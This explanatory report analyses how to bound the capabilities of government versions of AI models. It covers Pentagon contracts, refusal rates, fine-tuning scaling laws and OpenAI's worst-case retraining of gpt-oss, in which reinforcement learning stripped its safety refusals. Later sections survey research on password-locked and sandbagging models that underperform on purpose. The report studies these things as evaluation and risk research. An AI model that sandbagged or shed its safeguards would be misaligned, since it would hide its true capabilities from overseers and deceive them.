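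Outsiders can measure *r* by giving the public model unclassified tasks and counting how many it declines. As long as the tasks resemble those the military sets, this gives an upper bound on the effect of the disputed clause without access to the government version. The count should include partial refusals, such as answers that leave out the dangerous step.

### What OpenAI has published about its safeguards

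OpenAI reached its agreement on classified networks on February 27, 2026 and defended it publicly the next day. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it would run the model only in the cloud and keep full control of its "safety stack", its name for the safeguards around the model. These include classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones. OpenAI said that it could update the classifiers after deployment and that staff with security clearances would stay involved. It also ruled out running the model on edge devices, which are computers outside a data centre, such as those on board a drone.

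This differs sharply from Anthropic's position, because the district court found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change a deployed model. OpenAI also wrote that it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, and that it would not remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. If that is accurate, its government version still declines some tasks, so an ordinary user of that version can't get everything the model is able to do.

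However, OpenAI's post does not rule out that the Pentagon's model refuses fewer requests than public ChatGPT. A developer can train a model to discuss targeting or malware with soldiers and still give it safety training on other subjects. OpenAI did not name the model, publish its refusal rate, or claim that it behaves like public ChatGPT.

The contract itself may conflict with OpenAI's safety stack. The language OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, asked which provision would prevail if the safety stack blocked a lawful use. The answer depends on contract language that OpenAI has not released. The Intercept (2026) made a similar complaint in March, when OpenAI had released only fragments of the deal and did not answer a request for specific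 wording.

These terms have also changed quickly. In June 2025 an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that any military use had to comply with the company's ban on developing or using weapons. Eight months later the published contract language allowed use for all lawful purposes, with limits on directing autonomous weapons. On March 2, 2026, after public criticism, OpenAI announced further limits on surveillance of Americans and said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had not yet signed the new surveillance language. A company's post is therefore a poor substitute for the signed contract, and an analyst should date every statement about the terms.

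Outsiders can't make the same comparison for Google. When The Intercept published its findings, it was still waiting for the government to produce the contracts for Google's and xAI's work on classified networks. Any terms on who may adjust Google's safety filters, and how far, would matter for the same reasons as the OpenAI clause. Until the government releases the contracts, an estimate for Gemini should allow for any refusal rate from zero to the public model's.

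### Security authorisations and the May 2026 agreements

A security authorisation shows the level of secrecy at which a product may run, and so the earliest plausible date for its use there, but not necessarily which model the product uses. According to TechRepublic, Google already had isolated cloud systems authorised for Secret and Top Secret data when it won its 2025 award. The Pentagon did not announce Google's agreement to deploy its AI on classified networks until May 2026, about ten months later. An analyst who dated Gemini's arrival from the cloud authorisation could have been wrong by most of a year.

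The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced the May deals with eight companies, but a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not disclose whether it would pay anything, or how much.

The number eight also overstates how many models the Pentagon gained. Under Secretary Emil Michael described the group as a mix of open-source developers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure firms such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. An agreement with an infrastructure firm may provide computing power, another company's model, or both.

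Reflection, a start-up backed by NVIDIA, is the hardest of the eight to assess. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth in July 2026 why he had chosen a company that had yet to release any model. Without a public base model, outside analysts have nothing to test. They would have to base their lower bound for Reflection's product on the Pentagon's agreement to deploy it, which is weak evidence when nobody outside knows what the selection required.

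Warren complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts except that they permit all "lawful operational use". She requested the full text of each agreement and asked whether the terms were identical and what tests the Pentagon runs to compare models from different suppliers. An answer about the tests would help outsiders estimate what the models can do more than the award figures would.

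The Pentagon cited usage as evidence of success, reporting that more than 1.3 million employees had produced "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. If that means between 20 and 90 million, the average user wrote between 15 and 69 prompts, or at most about three a week. These figures show how widely the Pentagon has distributed AI tools, but a mediocre model could be used just as much.

### Budget lines and job advertisements

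A budget line, an item in the spending plan that the Pentagon sends to Congress, can reveal a programme before any contract exists. If a line for adapting language models rose from $20 million to $300 million, an analyst could reasonably expect more training work within a year or two. But Congress may grant less than the Pentagon requests, a single line often funds dozens of unrelated projects, and some programmes appear only in classified parts of the budget. According to the award notices, the first $2 million for each company came from research and development funds. This fits the description of the deals as prototypes, though agencies can also use such funds to test an existing product.

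Job advertisements may mention things that a company's press office would leave out, because companies write them for applicants. A vacancy for an engineer with a Top Secret clearance and experience in reinforcement learning would suggest that a supplier planned to do post-training in a classified setting, but not that it had done any. Companies also reuse standard wording, advertise posts that they never fill, and use "training" to mean teaching people as well as changing a model. An advertisement is most useful when it matches a contract amendment or a new authorisation from the same months.

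### Work that the contracts do not show

Models often reach the military through another company's product. CDAO's 2025 announcement lists several such routes, including Ask Sage, which runs the Army's workspace for language models, and Maven, the Palantir software through which Claude reached classified networks. The government's contract may then name only the intermediary. HigherGov shows no subcontracts under OpenAI's prototype agreement, and its page *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* shows none under Anthropic's. But neither entry would show a deal in which the AI company is the subcontractor.

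Procurement records can also miss access through cloud companies. In 2023 OpenAI's terms barred military use, but the Pentagon could still use its models through Microsoft, which had a licence to the technology and did not apply the same policy, according to TechRadar. A search for contracts with OpenAI would have found nothing, wrongly suggesting that the Pentagon had no access. Analysts therefore need to search for resellers and cloud services as well as developers, and to treat the absence of a contract as very weak evidence that an agency lacks access.

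Work that a company pays for itself is even harder to trace. An Anthropic executive said the company paid to develop Claude Gov itself. Prices for civilian agencies can also be far below the cost of the work involved. In September 2025 xAI offered Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per organisation for 18 months. GSA (2025), the government's central purchasing agency, announced that xAI would also assign engineers to help agencies use it, which would cost far more than the price charged. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1, Google charged 47 cents and Meta charged nothing.

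## How much extra training adds, and how the gain grows

Anthropic told a court that it had fine-tuned a version of Claude for classified networks, and in its contracts the Pentagon anticipated "refinement" of its suppliers' models. Neither the court papers nor the contracts give a figure for what the extra training added. Experiments on open-weight models indicate how much a supplier could plausibly have added, and how the gain grows with data, model size and computing power.

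Most of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones and tested them on tasks such as translation, mathematics or customer support rather than intelligence work. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

### What fine-tuning does to recent open-weight models

The most detailed recent measurements come from Baseten, a company that adapts open-weight models for business customers. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four customer tasks, labelled security, leasing, support and docs. They worked with each customer to build an automatic test of the task.

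A before-and-after comparison used models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, fine-tuning raised scores by 0.32 to 0.66 on three of the tasks. It added very little on leasing, where the models already scored well. Training on one task also lowered the average score on each of the others, by 0.05 to 0.44. Fine-tuning also made models worse at following instructions in general. On a standard test of this ability, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 before training, 0.73 after two passes through the support examples, and 0.34 after eight.

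The lower bound for a government version has to allow for losses like these on tasks unrelated to its speciality. A supplier that mixes general examples into the training can probably avoid a loss as large as 0.44, but an outsider cannot check whether it did.

The gains may be somewhat overstated. To prepare the training examples, a model revised each draft answer until it passed the customer's own test, and the researchers then scored the finished models with the same test.

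Fine-tuning can also be cheap enough to escape notice in spending records. O'Neill and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA typically achieved 98% of the improvement while training 3% to 13% as many parameters. An obligation of $2 million therefore does not rule out useful fine-tuning, even if the supplier spent none of its own money.

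### Expressing a gain as training compute

A rise of 0.32 on one of Baseten's customer tests and a rise of ten points on a mathematics exam have no common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. Their compute-equivalent gain takes four steps to calculate:

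1. Train a model with compute C, in the most efficient way, and record its score, p.
2. Apply the post-training method to a model trained with the same compute and record the new score, p\*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute with which a model would reach p\* without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One example is Toolformer, an early model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3, which had no such tools, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly 20 times the 1.5 × 10²² or so in Toolformer's original training. Matching GPT-3 would have meant a compute-equivalent gain of about 20, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was more than 20.

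Davidson and colleagues applied the method to published results from fourteen techniques and ran no experiments of their own. Most of the gains they could estimate were above 5, and some were above 20. Any fine-tuning involved usually cost less than 1% of the original training compute, though some techniques made the model far more expensive to run. Two rows from their table show how differently the costs can fall:

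| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, above 67 on mathematics tests | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a trained checker | Above 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |

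To benefit from scientific fine-tuning, an agency would need a supplier willing to do a substantial training run. The checker would be cheap to train, but the agency would have to pay for 200 times as much computing on every question. It could afford that for a few hundred important questions, but probably not for a chatbot with a million users.

### Why a large gain on one test is not a general gain

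Extra training compute tends to improve a model at almost everything, while most post-training methods improve it at far fewer tasks. A gain of 20 therefore does not make a model equivalent to one trained with 20 times the compute. Toolformer gained more than 20 on some tests but nothing in translation, although it had a translation tool. The methods that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early assistant, had an estimated gain above 3,900 at following instructions, which OpenAI had trained it to do, but added nothing on many standard language tests.

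The arithmetic can also produce enormous numbers from ordinary improvements. If ten times more compute raises a score by s points, then an improvement of Δ points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(Δ/s), where ^ means "to the power of". In one of the paper's examples, a program that let a model explore several lines of action raised a question-answering score by 39 points. GPT-4, which used roughly ten times the compute of GPT-3.5, scored 15 points higher than it on the same test, so the gain is 10^(39/15), or about 400. If GPT-4 had scored only 5 points higher, the gain from the same 39-point improvement would have been about 63 million. A huge figure may therefore mean only that extra compute barely raises scores on that test. Davidson and colleagues called their figure of 400 very uncertain because it rests on two data points.

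They also warned that researchers may choose tests on which their methods look good. Some methods can't help the strongest models. A small model called Orca gained about tenfold by imitating answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but a company whose model already leads the field has no better model to imitate.

Double counting is probably a bigger danger for a present-day estimate than any of these. Developers now build many of the 2023 methods into their public models, including instruction training, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. An analyst who starts from a current public model and multiplies by the gains from those methods counts them twice. Only methods that the supplier kept out of the public version, or applied more intensively for the government, count toward the capability gap. The 2023 figures still show that cheap changes to a finished model can matter, which is why Davidson and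 colleagues wanted developers to leave a safety buffer for later improvements.

### More data or a larger model

A supplier that wants a better government version can collect more training examples or start from a larger model. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, compared the two at OpenAI. They trained models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on programs in the Python language, and worked out how much Python the earlier training had been worth. The result followed a simple law:

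D_T = k × D_F^d × N^m

- D_T is the amount of extra Python, in characters, that a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without any earlier training.
- D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, also in characters.
- N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode words and their positions.
- k is a constant that depends on the earlier training data.
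- d and m are exponents that show how quickly the benefit grows with data and with model size. They were 0.18 and 0.38.

Hernandez and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, with 40 million parameters, on 300,000 characters of Python. Its earlier training on ordinary text was worth about 1,000 times that much Python. The law holds only when fine-tuning data is scarce, which is likely for a rare dialect or a narrow class of intelligence reports. The researchers tested the law only on Python and were unsure whether it would hold for other kinds of data.

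Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, measured the finished model's performance directly. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 16 billion parameters to translate and summarise, and fitted this law:

L = A / (N^m × D_F^d) + E

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the correct text. N is the number of parameters, and D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data. A is a constant that depends on the task. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. For English–German translation with full fine-tuning, d was 0.15, m was 0.52 and E was 0.75.

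Suppose a translation model starts with a loss of 1.15, which is 0.40 above E. Ten times more data multiplies this avoidable loss of 0.40 by 10^(−0.15), or 0.71, which removes 29% of it and brings the total loss down to about 1.03. Making the model ten times larger instead multiplies the avoidable loss by 10^(−0.52), or 0.30, which removes 70% of it and brings the total loss down to about 0.87.

| Task and source | d | m | Ten times more data | Ten times larger model | Extra data that would match the larger model |
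|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python (Hernandez and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0.38 | Benefit of earlier training × 1.5 | × 2.4 | About 130 times |
| English–German translation (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.15 | 0.52 | Avoidable loss falls 29% | Falls 70% | About 2,900 times |
| Summarising news (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.087 | 0.24 | Falls 18% | Falls 42% | About 570 times |

The last column is calculated as 10^(m/d). It is an extrapolation, especially for translation, where the experiments covered only a 45-fold range of data. But the larger model has a wide advantage in all three rows.

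Newer models behave much the same way. O'Neill and colleagues found model-size exponents between 0.31 and 0.51 in the Qwen3 family. When they tripled the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000, the loss fell by about 20% on leasing and 8% on security. If all of the loss is avoidable, those falls imply data exponents of roughly 0.20 and 0.08, above and below the 0.15 for translation.

An analyst therefore learns more from identifying the public base model than from guessing how many classified documents the supplier used. Getting the base model wrong by one generation could throw off the estimate more than getting the amount of data wrong by a factor of 100.

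A small dataset can still produce a sizeable gain, however. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes experiments that trained two recent models (7 and 8 billion parameters) on worked examples with long chains of reasoning. For the same number of training updates, the models scored higher on hard mathematics and science questions after many passes through a few examples than after fewer passes through many. O'Neill and colleagues found the opposite on their customers' tasks, where new examples lowered the loss more than repetition did. But the two studies used different measures, and in the Baseten runs the test scores often held steady or rose while the loss got worse. A few thousand well-chosen solutions from cleared experts might therefore improve a model's reasoning more than the laws above suggest.

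### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

In reinforcement learning, the model practises on tasks that software can score, so a supplier may be able to improve the model by using more computing power instead of new documents. A rich customer could in principle pay for a great deal of this training. The upper limit on a government version's capability then depends on whether the gain keeps growing as training increases.

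Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on this question. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems and tracked the share they solved from a set kept out of training. Progress was slow at first, then fast, and then levelled off along this curve:

R = R₀ + (S − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

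- R is the share of problems the model solves after it has used compute C for reinforcement learning.
- R₀ is the share it solved at the start.
- S is the ceiling, the share it would approach with unlimited compute (the paper calls it A).
- M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain (C_mid in the paper).
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For example, a model that starts at 0.30, with a ceiling of 0.60 and a B of 2, reaches 0.45 with compute M, 0.57 with three times as much, and about 0.597 with ten times as much. A customer who paid for a thousand times as much would gain almost nothing more. If outsiders knew the ceiling, they could use it as an upper bound without knowing the budget.

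Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000 hours. When they repeated a run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by only about 0.02.

Each ceiling applies to one model, one set of training problems and one training method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, as did using a larger model, which surpassed the smaller model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Outsiders can't run these experiments on a closed model and don't know the supplier's method, so they can only use a ceiling measured on an open-weight model and add a generous margin.

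The ceiling may also lie beyond what researchers can observe. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters and fitted two curves to the early part of each run: the levelling curve above, and a straight line in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They then continued training to nearly twice the compute. A run on mathematics and programming levelled off as the first curve predicted, but a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. They also note that Meta reported straight-line gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. The share of problems solved can't exceed 100%, so such gains must eventually slow, but this could happen too late to give a useful bound.

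The analyst also needs to know where the public model is on the curve. Developers have greatly increased the reinforcement learning in their public models in recent years. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. In mathematics and programming, a government version therefore probably starts near the flat part of the curve, where further training adds little. On a military task that no public model has practised, it may start near the bottom, so the upper bound should be much higher.

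### Testing the public model with many attempts

Outsiders can get a rough idea of what reinforcement learning might add by giving the public model many attempts at each task. If the model solves a problem once in 200 tries, training can make that success common, but reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds.

This view has good but incomplete support. Cheng and colleagues found that training most often increased the number of problems a model solved on a single attempt but reduced the number it solved within 1,024 attempts, particularly in mathematics. The training mostly made the models better at using methods they already had. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, training a Qwen model only on mathematics raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. An analyst who used the original 34% as an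 upper bound would have underestimated how often the trained model could succeed within 1,024 attempts.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers one reason such a bound can fail. A model may have every skill a task needs but never combine them into a full solution. In tests of three small models on artificial tasks, reinforcement learning sometimes failed to help such models. Training on a modest number of examples that combined the skills was enough to produce some successes, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. A supplier could do the same for a military task by having experts write a few hundred complete solutions. So if a public model can do each step of a task but never finishes it, an analyst should leave room for a large gain. If the model can't do the steps either, a large gain would require much more new training material.

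Results from games give some support to the emphasis on the starting model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models on chess and could predict their strength after reinforcement learning from how well they had predicted text in their original training. Models with more original training data also improved faster. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, made accurate predictions in two computer games for up to a hundred times more compute. However, this worked only with a relative rating like the one chess players use, because the average game score did not rise smoothly. They also argue that some environments will not follow a scaling law. Neither team tested anything like intelligence analysis, so a curve fitted to mathematics or games is weak evidence about how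 quickly a model would improve at it.

### Whether general models overtake specialised ones

Many people in the industry expect any specialised model to fall behind the next general one. If they are right, a government version has at most a short lead over public models. The best-known cases date from 2023. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, on a mix of general and financial text. Before the end of the year, GPT-4 had beaten it on several standard financial tests without special financial training. In medicine, Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam. About six months later, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 with elaborate prompting and no medical fine-tuning.

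Both cases compare a specialised model with another company's general model, which was probably stronger to begin with. Specialisation did not make up for a weaker starting point in these cases, but it may still have improved the models. Prompting, which is a form of elicitation, also contributed substantially to the medical result.

Minerva, the model behind the scientific fine-tuning in the table above, allows a fairer comparison because Google made it from its own general model, PaLM. Davidson and colleagues compared versions of different sizes. On the two hardest tests, a Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat a PaLM with 540 billion, even though the PaLM used 67 times more compute. On two easier tests, the same PaLM slightly outscored a Minerva with 62 billion parameters, using about nine times the compute.

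The training data may be part of the explanation. Standard cleaning software often strips the symbols out of mathematical text, but Google's researchers kept them in. PaLM had therefore seen much less properly written mathematics than its size suggests. A specialised model is likely to keep its lead longest where general training data is similarly poor, as it may be for a rare dialect or the format of a classified report.

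The compute-equivalent gain can be used to estimate how long such a lead would last. If a specialised model has a gain of g on a task, and the compute used to train general models grows by a factor of r each year, general models catch up after log g / log r years. If r is 4, a gain of 5 lasts about 14 months, a gain of 20 about 26 months and a gain of 67 about three years. Better training methods would shorten these times, since general models would improve faster than their compute alone implies.

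This calculation assumes that the specialised model stays as it is, but the supplier can repeat the fine-tuning on each new general model, using the same data. Recent measurements suggest that this would still help. O'Neill and colleagues found that tripling the number of examples reduced loss by nearly the same percentage whether the model had 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. But on their leasing task, the models did well from the start and fine-tuning barely helped. The same will probably become true of more tasks as general models improve. These experiments compared each model only with its own fine-tuned version, and they tested the effect of extra data only up to 14 billion parameters.

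This evidence suggests that the expectation is fairly reliable for an old government version doing work that resembles public text. A Claude Gov model from early 2025 almost certainly trails the public models of late 2026 at writing software or summarising a report in English. The expectation is unreliable for a recent version that the supplier has fine-tuned again, or for a task that depends on non-public material. Even training on secret material gives a specialised model only a limited advantage, because an agency can give a newer general model the same documents through retrieval.

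## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published an experiment that comes closer than most to what a government's supplier might do. Before releasing gpt-oss as an open-weight model, OpenAI trained the finished model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It wanted to know how capable an outside party could make the model.

### Why and how OpenAI retrained the model

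A company can update or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined user can retrain. They therefore retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has 117 billion parameters.

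OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches the framework's "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The framework also covers AI that improves itself, but the team left this out because gpt-oss was far from the High level in that area and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

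OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought the refusal rate close to zero and left general ability intact. It also used reinforcement learning to train one version on biology, with expert material and a web browser, and another on cybersecurity, with hacking exercises and a computer terminal. OpenAI did not release either version.

For comparison, the team used three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. In the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

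### Results in biology

OpenAI ran four main biology tests. One has multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that textbooks leave out, and another requires long written answers about biological threats. The other two, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, test whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. The procedures in TroubleshootingBench are not available online.

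*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* presents its scores in charts. The model scores below, in percent, are transcribed from a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes. The expert scores are OpenAI's own.

| Test | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | Browser added | Biology training added | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 80 |
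| Long written answers | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | About 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The released model scored 0 on the long answers because it declined every question. Removing refusals accounted for 62.5 points of the rise to 71.5, so most of the rise doesn't reflect greater ability. The biology training itself added between 0.3 and 4.6 points, less than the uncertainty in some of the scores. Wallace and colleagues also attributed most of the improvement to the browser and the removal of refusals.

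SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, supplied four more tests. After the biology training, the model's transcribed scores were 0.6 to 1.8 points lower on three of them and 0.3 points higher on the fourth. These changes are probably noise, and they give no sign that the training made the model better at biology in general.

The retrained model scored below o3 on three of the four main tests. The two were nearly level on practical know-how, where the retrained model is one point ahead in the paper's text but behind in the transcribed scores and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The retrained model was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though on most tests at least one other came close.

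### Results in cybersecurity

The team trained the cybersecurity version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into deliberately weak systems to find hidden text. They held back the professional-level challenges for the final test and counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. Training raised the score by less than the margin of error and left the model 3 percentage points below o3. The team also used five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to link many steps together, and no model solved any of them unaided.

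Wallace and colleagues gave several reasons for the small gain. The released gpt-oss had never refused a task in these tests, so removing refusals could not help. The browser seldom helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or dropping a promising approach too soon, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks.

This result qualifies the expectation that removing refusals matters most in fields such as hacking. How much it matters depends on the test, because a model may treat a contest puzzle as harmless but still refuse to attack a named company.

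OpenAI also tried having the model imitate successful solutions, and using software that had it choose the best of several next steps. Neither added more than four points. Repeated attempts were more promising, but a curve fitted to the results implied that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An agency could make that many attempts on its own test systems, but doing so on a live network would probably alert the defenders.

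### The decision to release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, and Wallace and colleagues wrote that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

OpenAI's case for release was that the model could not do enough to count as High even after hostile retraining, and that it added little to what people could already download. The second claim was stronger than the test scores suggest, because the team had not retrained the other open-weight models and had mostly tested them without a browser, so those models could do more than their scores showed. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in this kind of argument, which is that a series of releases could each add little and together bring open-weight models to a dangerous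 level.

Three outside reviewers examined the method before release and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them. One reviewer was the non-profit evaluator METR (2025), which worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore compare gpt-oss with o3 but can't check how far either model is from High.

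### When the best attempt is an upper bound

A retrained model's score directly shows only what someone has achieved. OpenAI noted in the model card that its hacking scores were probably lower bounds, because better tools or training could raise them. Treating such a score as an upper bound assumes that OpenAI came close to the most it could get out of gpt-oss and that no other party could get much more. Suppose the retrained model scores 72, but OpenAI could have reached 75 with more effort and a better-equipped party, such as a government, could reach 85. Then 72 would be a fair estimate of the limit for a criminal group but too low for a government.

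The experiments support the assumption about OpenAI's own effort fairly well in cybersecurity, where several methods gave only small gains. In biology, letting the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer did not help. But Wallace and colleagues noted that they might have fallen short because their training sets were small and covered the necessary skills unevenly, and their tools were basic.

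They also suggested that further training on raw text might add knowledge, since OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data. They found little sign that this filtering had weakened gpt-oss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that other teams have found large effects from filtering, and suggests that the details of how a developer filters may matter. If thorough filtering has left a public base model without some knowledge, the upper bound on a government version should be higher.

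OpenAI defined the outside party as a skilled group that had millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. A state agency working with a supplier differs from such a group in most respects.

| Assumption | In the study | For an agency and its supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | A computing budget of $1 million to $10 million | May fail, because a government can pay for more |
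| Data | Public, in-house and machine-made examples | Fails where the agency has relevant secret records |
| Skill | OpenAI's most effective training methods | Mostly holds, because the suppliers are similar companies |
| Tools | A browser, a terminal and simple supporting software | Fails if the agency connects specialised software |
| Base model | gpt-oss | Fails, because suppliers have stronger models |

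No public evidence shows that government effort has exceeded the study's range. The Pentagon's initial commitments of about $2 million per supplier fall within it, though spending a full $200 million ceiling would exceed it at least twentyfold. The study's assumption about data is weaker, because the hacking exercises contained no real software flaws unknown to the software's makers, and an agency that collects such flaws could train a model on them.

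The base model matters most, because a supplier that starts from a stronger model can outscore the retrained gpt-oss without any special training, as o3 did on most of these tests. METR noted that OpenAI had not asked it to consider parties with more resources than the study assumed, so its review is no reassurance about what governments could do.

### Whether fine-tuning brings out hidden ability

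An upper bound obtained by retraining will be too low if the model has abilities that the retraining fails to bring out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested for this by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained models, most with about 7 billion parameters, to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned these models without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back.

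On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single good example often recovered most of the ability. A multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others. But when the examples were often wrong, performance stayed lower no matter how many the researchers used. On a task that required explaining faults in computer code, fine-tuning on good examples never restored full performance. When the researchers had only poor examples but could score the model's answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, unless the examples were too poor.

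For a government version, this suggests that a few cleared experts could bring out whatever a public model already knows about their work. A well-run retraining experiment is therefore unlikely to miss much of that ability. The main exception is tasks the model can do better than any available expert, because nobody can write good enough examples of them. The experiments did not measure what tools or very large training runs add, so they are useful evidence about elicitation but provide little evidence about new skills.

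Fine-tuning is still the standard against which researchers compare other methods. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the most widely used way to recover abilities from a model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) presents an alternative that changes the model's internal signals and works better on multiple-choice reasoning than on code. However, these results come largely from models that researchers had told or trained to hold back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals.

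### Retraining a stand-in for a closed model

OpenAI could retrain gpt-oss because it had the model's parameters, but outsiders don't have the parameters of Claude or Gemini. Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service, but the developer controls the method and can screen the data. The alternative is to retrain a similar model whose parameters are available, measure how much it improves, and apply that gain to the closed model.

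The analyst picks a stand-in for the public base model: the open-weight model that scores closest to it on the relevant tasks. The analyst removes the stand-in's refusals, records its score, retrains it on the task, and tests it again on problems it has not seen. The difference between the two scores is the gain from training.

This figure has to exclude the effect of refusals, because the closed model has its own refusal rate. For the long written answers, applying the full rise of 71.5 points to a closed model that already answers every question would give an absurd result. If that model also has a browser, only the last 4.6 points of the rise are relevant.

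Adding percentage points can also produce impossible scores near the top of the scale. If training raises the stand-in from 30% to 45%, adding the same 15 points to a closed model that starts at 90% gives 105%. An analyst can avoid this by working with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The stand-in's odds rise from 0.43 to 0.82, a factor of 1.9. Multiplying the closed model's starting odds of 9 by 1.9 gives about 17, or a score of roughly 94%. A compute-equivalent gain is another possible unit, with the drawbacks already described.

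The carried-over figure can be wrong in either direction, and the distance between the two models is a large part of the reason. In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model then about to become open-weight. They compared it with leading closed US models, whose safeguards they had switched off. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported these averages:

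| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Software flaws for which the model gained full control of the target program, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |

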